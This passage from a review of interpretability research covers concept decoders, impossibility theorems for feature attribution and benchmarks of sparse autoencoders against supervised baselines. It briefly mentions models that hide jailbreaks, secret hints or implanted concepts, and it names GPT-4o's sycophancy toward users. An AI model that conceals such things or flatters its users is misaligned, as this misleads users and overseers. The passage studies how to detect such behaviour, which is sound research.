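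Steinhardt had also been working on tools that do not answer questions. In a talk in December 2024, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, he presented a system that describes in words what makes a neuron active, and rated its descriptions as equal to or slightly better than people's. His 2025 proposal is more ambitious and has three parts:

1. Choose a task that an assistant could do well only by learning something important about a model's internal structure. It might have to predict what happens when researchers alter the activations, or find neurons whose removal turns a behaviour on or off.
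2. Train the assistant on this task with a large amount of data.
3. Make what the assistant has learned available to people, either through the design of the network or by rewarding good explanations.

Huang, Choi and colleagues, including Steinhardt, built an assistant of this kind in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025). Its task is to predict a model's behaviour from the model's activations. An encoder compresses the activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder makes the prediction from this list alone. The researchers first train both parts on ordinary web text, then train the assistant further to answer users' questions.

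The web text supplies almost unlimited training examples, because the model's own output serves as the right answer for each one. Steinhardt values sparse features because the list of concepts lets a person inspect the information the decoder received. He suggests that later assistants could use more structured descriptions, such as logical formulas, to show how concepts combine. Developers could also reward an assistant for helping people understand a model, using another language model in place of people during training.

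Huang and colleagues report that their decoders became more accurate and more interpretable as training was scaled up. They also report that the decoders revealed jailbreaks, secret hints and implanted concepts that the models hid or failed to mention. These results are encouraging, although they come from the method's developers. For the comparison with language models to hold, the decoders must also improve on kinds of question that were not in their training data.

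More training would not necessarily give an assistant more insight into the model. The assistant might learn to work out what the surrounding text is about and guess the output from that, which would raise its score without teaching it much about how the model works. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that agents with activation-reading tools predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than agents that only read the transcript. Larger or better-trained assistants might gain an advantage on that task.

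### Theories with unexpected uses

An assistant could understand a model even if no person does. Steinhardt expects that a large enough assistant would come close to a complete understanding, and that its users would get only the answers they ask for. Other researchers want people to have a theory of how models work, even if nobody can yet say how they will use it.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the view that AI is a branch of engineering and can advance without deep theories. He compares people who hold this view to epidemiologists who think they can do without genetics, or structural engineers who think they can do without models of wind shear. He writes that doubting a particular new theory is reasonable, but that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products. As examples, he says people considered theoretical physics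 irrelevant until the atomic bomb, number theory until modern encryption, and information theory until digital communication.

These examples show that theories can have important uses that nobody foresaw. Potts chose only fields that succeeded, so the examples don't show that this always happens.

Potts's examples from AI are more relevant to the question. Early transformers, the networks behind current language models, marked each token with its absolute position in the text. Researchers studied the limitations of this scheme and found others that worked better at scale, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts uses this case against sceptics who cite the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's claim that scaling up simple systems always beats customising them with human knowledge. Scaling the old scheme would not have been enough, and the researchers who replaced it did not have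 to build in any assumptions about knowledge. However, Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability, which makes such successes easier to find.

Potts is less positive about safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing its later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit (a group of components that together carry out some function) or any particular activations to find or solve the problem. Potts concludes that he still has no success story in safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial tests of its behaviour in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to fail eventually.

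Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that understanding might stay useful for longer than a fix found without it, because future AI systems will probably differ from current ones. Someone who understands why a fix works has a better idea of which changes would break it than someone who only knows that it works. Gao also compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers see inside a running program. Without one, they have to print out a few values at a time and may not notice that their basic assumptions are wrong.

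Gao measures progress partly by how small a circuit researchers need to explain a behaviour. A circuit published in 2022 contained over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models to be easier to interpret, so the two results are not directly comparable. Gao also acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of.

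One reader of Gao's post objected that full understanding is impossible, because a person cannot hold in mind all the detail that a model contains. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could invalidate the answer. The reader wrote that if Gao would accept less certainty, it is unclear how his approach differs from the pragmatic one.

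The argument for theory also supports general methods only indirectly. Each of Gao's circuits explains one behaviour, so researchers may have to do very narrow work on the way to a broad theory. The theory might then help them build better specialised tools.

It more directly supports research without a stated use. David Bau made this case at a workshop in December 2025, when the organisers asked him about Nanda's pragmatic approach. In *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), he recalls that glassmakers in Venice around 1600 were making lenses for spectacles, which were enormously useful. Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope and showed the city's senators that it could pick out distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader replied that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been thinking about the great scientific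 questions of his time. Bau agreed and added that Galileo already found Copernicus's theory compelling. In this revised account, Galileo had a question in mind, even though he could not have named a use for his observations. He also depended on lenses that craftsmen had developed for practical purposes.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a similar objection in a comment under Google DeepMind's post. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. He expected that requiring research to produce benefits within ten years would steer people away from such work. Google DeepMind's team had written that it could not rule out success for more ambitious research, but that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps that researchers can check.

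Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He expects many such improvements together to reduce the risks from AI substantially. Ngo thinks they might, but only with luck. He would prefer research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognise before they had to rely on it.

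## Whether one explanation method can answer every question

A general method has to handle questions its developers did not anticipate. Researchers have proved limits on how well feature attribution methods can do this. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe feature attribution as the predominant approach in explainable AI.

### One number for each input

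Feature attribution gives each of a model's inputs, or features, a number for its importance to a prediction. Suppose a model gives the average loan applicant a 30% chance of repaying and gives one applicant 70%. To account for the difference of 40 percentage points, an attribution might assign +25 to her income, +20 to her low debts and −5 to her short time in her current job.

These numbers add up to exactly 40. Researchers call this property completeness. If $\varphi_j(f, x)$ is the attribution that feature $j$ receives when model $f$ makes a prediction for input $x$, a complete method satisfies

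$$\sum_j \varphi_j(f, x) = f(x) - f_{\text{base}}$$

where $f_{\text{base}}$ is the prediction used for comparison, here 30%. A method is linear if mixing two models mixes their attributions in the same proportions:

$$\varphi_j(af + bg, x) = a\,\varphi_j(f, x) + b\,\varphi_j(g, x)$$

Two of the best-known methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It holds some of the applicant's features fixed, averages the prediction over other people's values for the rest, and measures how far the average moves when it also fixes feature $j$. With $d$ features, SHAP does this for every set $S$ of the other features and takes a weighted average:

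$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the average prediction with the features in $S$ fixed. Integrated Gradients instead starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to $x$. Along the way it adds up the gradient, which is how steeply the prediction changes with each feature:

$$\varphi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

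SHAP compares the prediction for $x$ with the average prediction over many inputs, while Integrated Gradients compares it with the prediction for a baseline input. Both methods' attributions therefore depend on how the model behaves on inputs that may be very different from $x$.

### A model with one feature

When a model has only one feature, completeness settles the SHAP attribution by itself. It is the prediction minus the average prediction.

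Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a user asks about $x = 0.5$. The models $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 1 - x$ both predict 0.5, which is also their average prediction, so the attribution is zero for both. But if the user wants to know whether raising $x$ would raise the prediction, the answer is yes for the first model and no for the second. Two queries, at 0.4 and 0.6, are enough to tell the models apart, because the first returns 0.4 and 0.6 while the second returns 0.6 and 0.4.

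The midpoint is an exception for straight lines. At $x = 0.8$, the two attributions are 0.3 and −0.3, and their signs match the slopes. Someone who knew the model was a straight line could therefore recover its slope from the attribution at any point except the midpoint.

This stops working once the model can be nonlinear. Let $h$ be a model whose prediction rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.4 at $x = 0.6$, then falls with a slope of −1 until it reaches 1 at $x = 1$. Its average prediction is 0.9 and its prediction at 0.8 is 1.2, so the attribution there is 0.3, the same as for $f(x) = x$, even though $h$ is falling at that point and $f$ is rising.

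### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen to any complete and linear method, with any number of features. One of them, Been Kim, had earlier proposed the three levels of evaluation with Doshi-Velez.

They treat the use of an explanation as a test between two claims about how a model behaves near an input, such as "raising income raises the prediction" and "raising income lowers it". The user sees only the attributions and may apply any rule to choose between the claims. The models must come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions there are questions for which

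$$\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} \le 1$$

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Random guessing also gives a total of 1, so the attributions are no help with these questions.

The one-feature example shows why. If two models have the same attributions, any rule based on the attributions must return yes with the same probability $p$ for both. If yes is right for one model and wrong for the other, the TPR can be at most $p$ and the TNR at most $1 - p$. The model class must be rich enough to contain such pairs. A flexible model can have any slope near $x$ and make up for it elsewhere, as $h$ does with its steep rise below 0.6.

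The rates describe the worst case, so SHAP can still be right about many models. For linear models, it recovers the true coefficients. Its reliability in practice depends on how often real networks resemble $h$, and Bilodeau and colleagues report that their result also holds in experiments with neural networks on real data. A user who has only the attributions cannot tell whether SHAP is wrong about a particular network.

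The researchers give examples of questions people ask about models. A user wants to know how income affects the predicted probability of defaulting on a loan, and a developer wants to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. The researchers write that wanting to understand a model is "not well defined without a concrete downstream task".

Once the user has settled on a task, a simpler option is to run the model repeatedly on chosen inputs, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. More features require more queries, because the prediction can change in more directions.

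Ivanova and colleagues labelled their sycophancy data in much the same way, by comparing the model's answers with and without the user's view. This measures the view's effect directly but takes 100 runs per story. A probe or an activation oracle would be useful if it could give the same result from a single run.

Direct querying is itself a general method. It needs no labelled examples, and a user with a new question only has to choose different inputs. The theorem is therefore a reason to state the question before choosing what to compute, but it does not show that each question needs a specialised tool.

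### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

Researchers could respond by looking for a better attribution method. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed why no single method would be best for every purpose. They found that eight popular methods all do the same thing. Each replaces the complicated model $f$ with a simple one that imitates it around the input:

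$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple models allowed, which for all eight methods is the linear ones.
- $\mathcal{Z}$ is the neighbourhood, a rule for randomly changing the input $x$ by some amount $\xi$.
- $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on the changed input.

The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and matches the gradient of $f$. Vanilla Gradients is the same method with near-zero noise. Occlusion switches features off one at a time and matches the prediction. Integrated Gradients matches the gradient on scaled-down copies of the input.

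The bent model $h$ shows how much these choices can matter. At $x = 0.8$, with zero as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and as the "off" value for Occlusion, the results are:

| Method | Attribution | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | −1 | A small increase in $x$ lowers the prediction at this rate. |
| Occlusion | 1.2 | The prediction is 1.2 higher than it would be at zero. |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.2 | The same as for Occlusion, since there is only one feature. |
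| SHAP | 0.3 | The prediction is 0.3 above average. |

All four numbers are correct, but a user who wants to know what happens if $x$ rises slightly needs the first one. SmoothGrad can give either sign, depending on how much noise it adds. With very little noise, it agrees with Vanilla Gradients. If the two lines that make up $h$ continued beyond 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would include enough of the rising part for SmoothGrad to give about 0.15.

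Han and colleagues turned this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the largest error of the simple model that best approximates $f$ everywhere. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood. For $h$, the best straight line is $x + 0.4$, whose largest error is 0.4. The line $2 - x$ fits $h$ perfectly around 0.8, but at $x = 0$ it predicts 2 when the true value is 0.

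The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists. The proof constructs one around an input chosen to make the explanation fail, and nobody may ever ask about that neighbourhood. The theorem also sets no limit when $f$ is itself one of the simple models, because $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is then zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, such as measures of its economy and health, and used each method to explain the predictions for 100 test cases. They then changed the features that each method had rated least important. If a method's ratings were right, this should have barely affected the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the researchers set these features to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when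 they added random noise. Which methods did best depended on the kind of change used in the test, so researchers who choose a test without a question in mind may be favouring some methods over others.

In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Alicja Chaszczewicz (2023) found similar disputes over other kinds of explanation. In one well-known experiment she recounts, researchers compared maps of important pixels for a properly trained network with maps for networks that had random weights or had learned from random labels. Only two of the mapping methods fully passed the test. Later work argued that a failure could come from the particular combination of method, network and task, so even this check did not settle the question for all tasks. Chaszczewicz concludes that none of the methods she reviewed reliably explains models regardless of the task.

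### What one explanation leaves open

Vanilla Gradients is not complete, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it. It also gives the right sign for $h$ at 0.8. But a gradient describes only the effect of an infinitely small change in the input, and the output of a sufficiently irregular model could be falling at 0.8 and rising again at 0.801.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study whether several types of explanation are informative about a model. They begin with all the models that would make the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, by a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise. They prove that, in general, gradients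 are not informative about differentiable functions and SHAP is not informative about decision trees.

Extra guarantees can make an explanation informative. Gradients become informative if the developer can guarantee that the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. Suppose the slope of a model is −1 at the user's input and changes by at most 10 for each unit of $x$. Raising $x$ by 0.1 then lowers the prediction by between 0.05 and 0.15. Without the guarantee about curvature, the prediction could rise or fall.

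This measure is stricter than asking whether an explanation answers one question. The gradient gives the exact slope at a point, even for a very irregular model. But someone auditing a loan model usually wants to know how a realistic change in income would affect the model's output, which can't be determined from the gradient alone.

Other questions depend on more than the model. Haufe and colleagues describe a model with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that predicts a target $Y$. In their example $X_2$ has no relation to $Y$, and $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model adds the two inputs, because

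$$X_1 + X_2 = Y$$

The model needs $X_2$ to cancel the noise in $X_1$. Age could play the same role in a medical model if a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, the model would use age to correct the blood pressure reading. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients can all give such a feature high importance, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that older patients are at more risk. Direct queries would not prevent this mistake. They would correctly show that changing the age alone changes the prediction, but finding out whether age is related to the disease requires data about patients.

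A company may also want to know which feature matters most to its lending in general, not just to the copy of the model it trained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that in 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining a model with a different random seed changed the feature that SHAP ranked first. The paper traces this to features that carry overlapping information. SHAP computes its values correctly for each copy, but the main reason reported for refusing a loan could change from income to something else after retraining.

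### Methods that receive the question

The theorems of Bilodeau, Han and Günther all concern explanations that a method computes from the model and the input. The user may know the question when interpreting the result, but the method does not use it. In symbols, the user's answer is

$$\text{answer} = T\bigl(E(f, x),\, q\bigr)$$

where $E$ is the explanation method, $q$ is the question and $T$ is the user's way of reading the explanation. A method that takes the question as an input can give

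$$\text{answer} = A(f, x, q)$$

A method that adapts to the user's question can examine different parts of the model or run the model on different inputs. Given these definitions, the theorems do not rule out such a method answering every question correctly. This inference is not evidence that any existing method comes close.

Some researchers have designed formal languages for querying models. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) introduces one called FOIL, in which a user could ask whether a loan model would accept anyone with a certain combination of characteristics. The answers are provably faithful to the model, but users can only ask questions that FOIL can express, and answering them can take a lot of computation. *ExplAIner* (2026) proposes a language in which users specify the explanation they want, so that researchers don't have to design a separate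 algorithm for each kind. Some queries in this language probably have no fast solution, because many explanation tasks are inherently hard.

A system that accepts questions in words can still be subject to the theorems. *TalkToModel* (2022) describes a system that turns a user's question into a command. If someone asks why a person received a certain prediction, the system runs a feature-importance method and reports the resulting attribution. An answer based only on that attribution has the same limits. If someone asks how to get a different prediction, the system instead searches for changes to the input that would produce one, so the question does affect what it computes.

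LLM monitors and activation oracles also receive the question, and they accept a much wider range of questions than a formal language does. But they lack FOIL's guarantee, because a language model can misinterpret the question or give a plausible answer that has little to do with the model under study. An oracle that receives only activations also cannot distinguish between two cases with identical activations but different right answers, however the user words the question.

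## Known and unknown questions: sparse autoencoders against supervised baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without the user's question, so an analyst has to search its dictionary for a feature that fits. The dictionary could save a lot of work if it already contains the right concept, but an analyst who can name the concept can usually also collect examples of it or describe it to a language model. In early 2025, three research groups tested whether the dictionary is still useful when the analyst can do this.

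### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They examined two layers of each model and took 500 concepts per layer from published descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that contained it, and they paired these with 72 ordinary responses. The test set also included harder cases that used a related word in a different sense.

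One of the simplest specialised methods, difference-in-means, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{score} = w \cdot x$$

This is the same idea as the steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with more examples.

Wu and colleagues chose SAE features in two ways. In one, they took the feature whose published description named the concept. In the other, they ignored the descriptions and took the feature that best separated the labelled examples.

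For steering, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A second language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it included the concept ($c$), whether it followed the instruction ($i$) and whether it was fluent ($f$). The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. They tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported the result on five others.

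| Method | What it needs for each concept | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | A description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Examples with the concept | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both tasks | Labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
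| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | A description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | Labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | Labelled examples | 0.914 | not applicable |

Using labels to choose the SAE feature closed about 90% of the gap in detection between the SAE and difference-in-means. The SAE's poor result therefore seems to have come mostly from the descriptions, and less from a lack of suitable features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to pick out individual words and miss more abstract concepts. However, a classifier that only counted the words in the text did almost as well as the label-chosen feature, so most of these concepts could be detected from vocabulary alone.

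The labels were also unusually cheap to generate, at less than $0.00006 per example and under a cent for each concept's training data. A language model can easily write a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, but it cannot produce a reliable example of another model's sycophancy on request.

The steering results do not favour specialised methods as a group. The best method was prompting, which is general because it needs no labelled examples. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the SAE. Using labels to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse, so a feature that responds to a concept does not necessarily produce it.

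In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) also found that prompting worked better than changing activations. They tried to steer four models towards 10 simple topics, such as coffee and chess, on open-ended prompts. The best methods for changing activations were "lens" methods, which translate activations into scores for the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. One of them, the logit lens, needs no training data, yet it generally outperformed SAEs and linear probes. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned misleading cues and that many SAE features had the wrong descriptions. With the logit lens, every feature is already a word or part of one, so it needs no description. The method works well for coffee but would be much harder to use for sycophancy, which no single word identifies.

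### When labels are few or wrong

Wu and colleagues gave the specialised methods clean, balanced training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that might favour SAEs more. They expected SAEs to help most when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong.

A small calculation shows why this was reasonable. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, one of which is active exactly when a text contains the concept. An analyst has $n$ labelled texts, half with the concept and half without. An unrelated feature will match all the labels by chance with a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, if its activity on each text is independent of the others. The expected number of false matches is then at most

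$$\frac{16{,}384}{2^n}$$

which is 16 for 10 labels and only 1/64 for 20. Twenty labels would therefore almost always be enough to find the right feature. A linear probe with 1,000 weights could fit almost any labelling of 20 texts perfectly, so its success on the training data would be much weaker evidence that it had learned the concept.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page, a tweet was happy or an athlete played basketball. For each task, they ran Gemma-2-9B on the texts and recorded the activations at the last token. They then trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations.

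Someone who tries enough SAEs will find one that happens to do well on the test data. To avoid this, the researchers imitated a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. The practitioner tries every available method, keeps the one with the highest validation AUC, and applies it to the test set. The researchers measured how the test result changed when they added SAE probes to the options.

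- With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.
- With between 2 and 1,024 examples, adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any size.
- With between 5% and 95% of the examples positive, the result was the same.
- With up to half of the training labels flipped at random, validation data could not be trusted to pick the method. The researchers therefore compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

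SAE probes outperformed the baselines on individual tasks, and the practitioner chose them for up to 40 tasks in some conditions. But the practitioner could not reliably tell from validation results which tasks they would help with.

Peng and colleagues offer an explanation in their defence of SAEs. The SAE computes its features from the activations, so it cannot add anything to what the activations already reveal about a concept. In the notation of information theory,

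$$I(c; z) \le I(c; x)$$

where $I(c; x)$ is how much knowing the activations $x$ reduces uncertainty about the concept $c$, and $I(c; z)$ is the same for the features $z$. Peng and colleagues go further and say that an SAE's reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original. That need not be true for any particular concept, because the information lost may have nothing to do with it.

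The inequality also can't explain the result by itself. A linear probe reduces thousands of activations to a single score, which loses far more information than an SAE does, but nobody counts this against the probe because a good classifier discards everything except the concept. The inequality limits what an analyst could achieve with unlimited labels, but an analyst with only 20 labels has to find the relevant information among everything else. An SAE could help with that even though it loses some information.

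The SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues tested evidently did not help enough. In the calculation above, a single feature matched the concept exactly, but in the experiments, probes with more features did better, which suggests that many concepts were spread across several features or only partly present. A feature could also be narrower than the concept the researchers had in mind. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. Across eight tasks with changed test data, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

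The advantage that the researchers had hoped for did appear on one dataset, CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one SAE feature was active on many sentences labelled grammatical that looked wrong. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On those disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the majority more often than an SAE probe with 128 features, which did considerably better than logistic regression. The feature had been learned without labels, so it could not have copied their mistakes. But its accuracy on the whole test set was about the same as the other classifiers', so it must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.

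The choice of baseline made a large difference. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes. They took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues made the same change on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. They then let the baseline use the whole text too, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had come from comparing a method that used the whole text with one that used only the last token.

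Peng and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to negative results like these by announcing in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

### Finding the variable a model uses

A classifier can detect information that the model does not use. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether methods could find the parts of a model's activations that carry a particular step of its reasoning.

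In one of the tasks, the model has to add two-digit numbers, and the researchers look for the part that records whether to carry a one. They check a candidate by transplanting it:

1. They run the model on $17 + 25$, where the units add up to 12 and a one must be carried.
2. They run it on $30 + 47$, where nothing is carried, and save the activations.
3. They run $17 + 25$ again, replacing only the candidate features with their saved values.

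If the features hold the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such experiments in which the model gives the predicted answer.

The best method overall was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled pairs like these to learn new directions in activation space. For SAEs, the researchers trained a mask to select the most useful features from the dictionary, and they trained the same kind of mask on raw neurons, the individual numbers in the list of activations. The results below are for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, averaged over its layers.

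| What the researchers looked for | DAS | Raw neurons | SAE features | Replacing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, simple multiple-choice questions | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Position of the right answer, school science questions | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| The continent a city is on | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Whether to carry a one | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

DAS's strong result is unsurprising, since the researchers trained it to maximise the score they then measured on new examples. The comparison between SAE features and raw neurons is more informative, because both used the same labels and selection procedure. If the SAE had separated the model's activations into more meaningful units, selecting from them should have worked better than selecting neurons. Mueller and colleagues found that it generally worked worse, apart from a one-point advantage on the continent task.

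Because the researchers used labelled pairs to select the SAE features, the benchmark tested whether a general dictionary is a good starting point for a specialised tool. On these tasks, the unprocessed activations were usually a better starting point.

### Choosing better features

Defenders of SAEs replied that researchers had been picking the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* distinguishes input features from output features. Input features mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, while output features have an understandable effect on what it writes (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*). This distinction fits the AxBench results, in which the features best at detecting concepts were no better at steering.

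Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, made a more direct challenge to AxBench. They kept its instructions and its rating system, but changed how they named and chose the features. Instead of using descriptions written by a language model, they downloaded posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". Their procedure had four steps:

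1. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which each SAE feature was active. If the share was above a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag.
2. They scored every pair of feature and tag with a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common the tag is, and left out tags with fewer than 50 posts.
3. They removed features that scored poorly on the measure of output effect from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*.
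4. They kept the 50 best pairs that remained.

They also steered differently. Wu and colleagues added a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, while Jørgensen and Hansen fixed the feature's activity at a chosen value $\alpha$. With a linear decoder, this amounts to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's current activity and $d_f$ is its direction. When the feature is inactive, $z_f$ is zero and the two approaches are the same.

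Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 values of the strength $\alpha$ for each feature. They say AxBench instead used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, so tuning it per feature probably does not explain the improvement.

On several forums, the SAE features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench. The improvement also appeared in a layer and on forums that the researchers had not used to tune their procedure. Removing the test of how features affect the output made only a modest difference. The selected features still steered better than randomly chosen ones when the researchers used the features' original descriptions, so the procedure was finding more effective features as well as describing them better.

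The paper's results support a weaker claim than its subtitle, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Prompting still did better overall, although the gap nearly closed when the researchers looked only at whether the answer included the concept. The LoRA result came from the original AxBench concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting did better on the Stack Exchange tags than on the original concepts, perhaps because the tags were simpler, so LoRA might have done better on them too. When the researchers tried the procedure on a Llama model with a different set of SAEs, they could not steer it well.

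Some of the successful answers were also odd. With the "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, an answer that scored 1.5 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for research than for products.

Their procedure depends on labels, which other people had already supplied. The dictionary remains general, and researchers can name many features in one pass through a forum without training a new tool for each. But a user with a concept that nobody has tagged would need new labelled posts. Even then, there might not be a matching feature, because the procedure starts with all possible pairs and keeps only the best 50. It is good at finding which concepts an SAE can steer, but these may not include the particular concept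 an analyst needs.

Even a well-chosen feature may not have the same effect in every context. Hoang and colleagues removed SAE features from Gemma-2-2B one at a time, in many contexts, and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed. If a feature controlled a single concept, the changes would all point in the same direction, but this was rare. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly structured effects, but these usually spanned several directions. Features involved in operations such as copying a word from the prompt had much more scattered effects, as expected when the copied word varies. These results suggest that tuning a feature on a few prompts may not be enough, although they do not directly test Jørgensen and Hansen's method, because the experiment removed features rather than strengthening them.

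Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of their SAEs at random starting values. These SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones at sparse probing and at editing a model's behaviour. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, researchers may be able to use labels to find a useful one even if the SAE never learned the concept in training. A good score after labelled selection is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned how the model represents the concept.

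### Concepts nobody specified

Detection and steering both begin with a concept that the researcher can name. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the concept is what the researcher is trying to find. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline can measure clicks, but does not know which of the headline's many possible properties to test. The answer may be a familiar property, such as surprise, but it counts as unknown because nobody could have specified in advance that it was the right one.

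Their main evidence is a method for generating hypotheses by Movva and colleagues, which works in three steps:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the texts.
2. Select the features that best predict the outcome, such as the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected feature, and treat the description as a hypothesis about what affects the outcome.

Movva's team compared the SAE method with selecting directly from the original representations, asking a language model for hypotheses, and older methods based on topics or short phrases. According to Peng and colleagues, the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and people rated them more helpful. Movva is also a joint lead author on the position paper, so this assessment is not independent.

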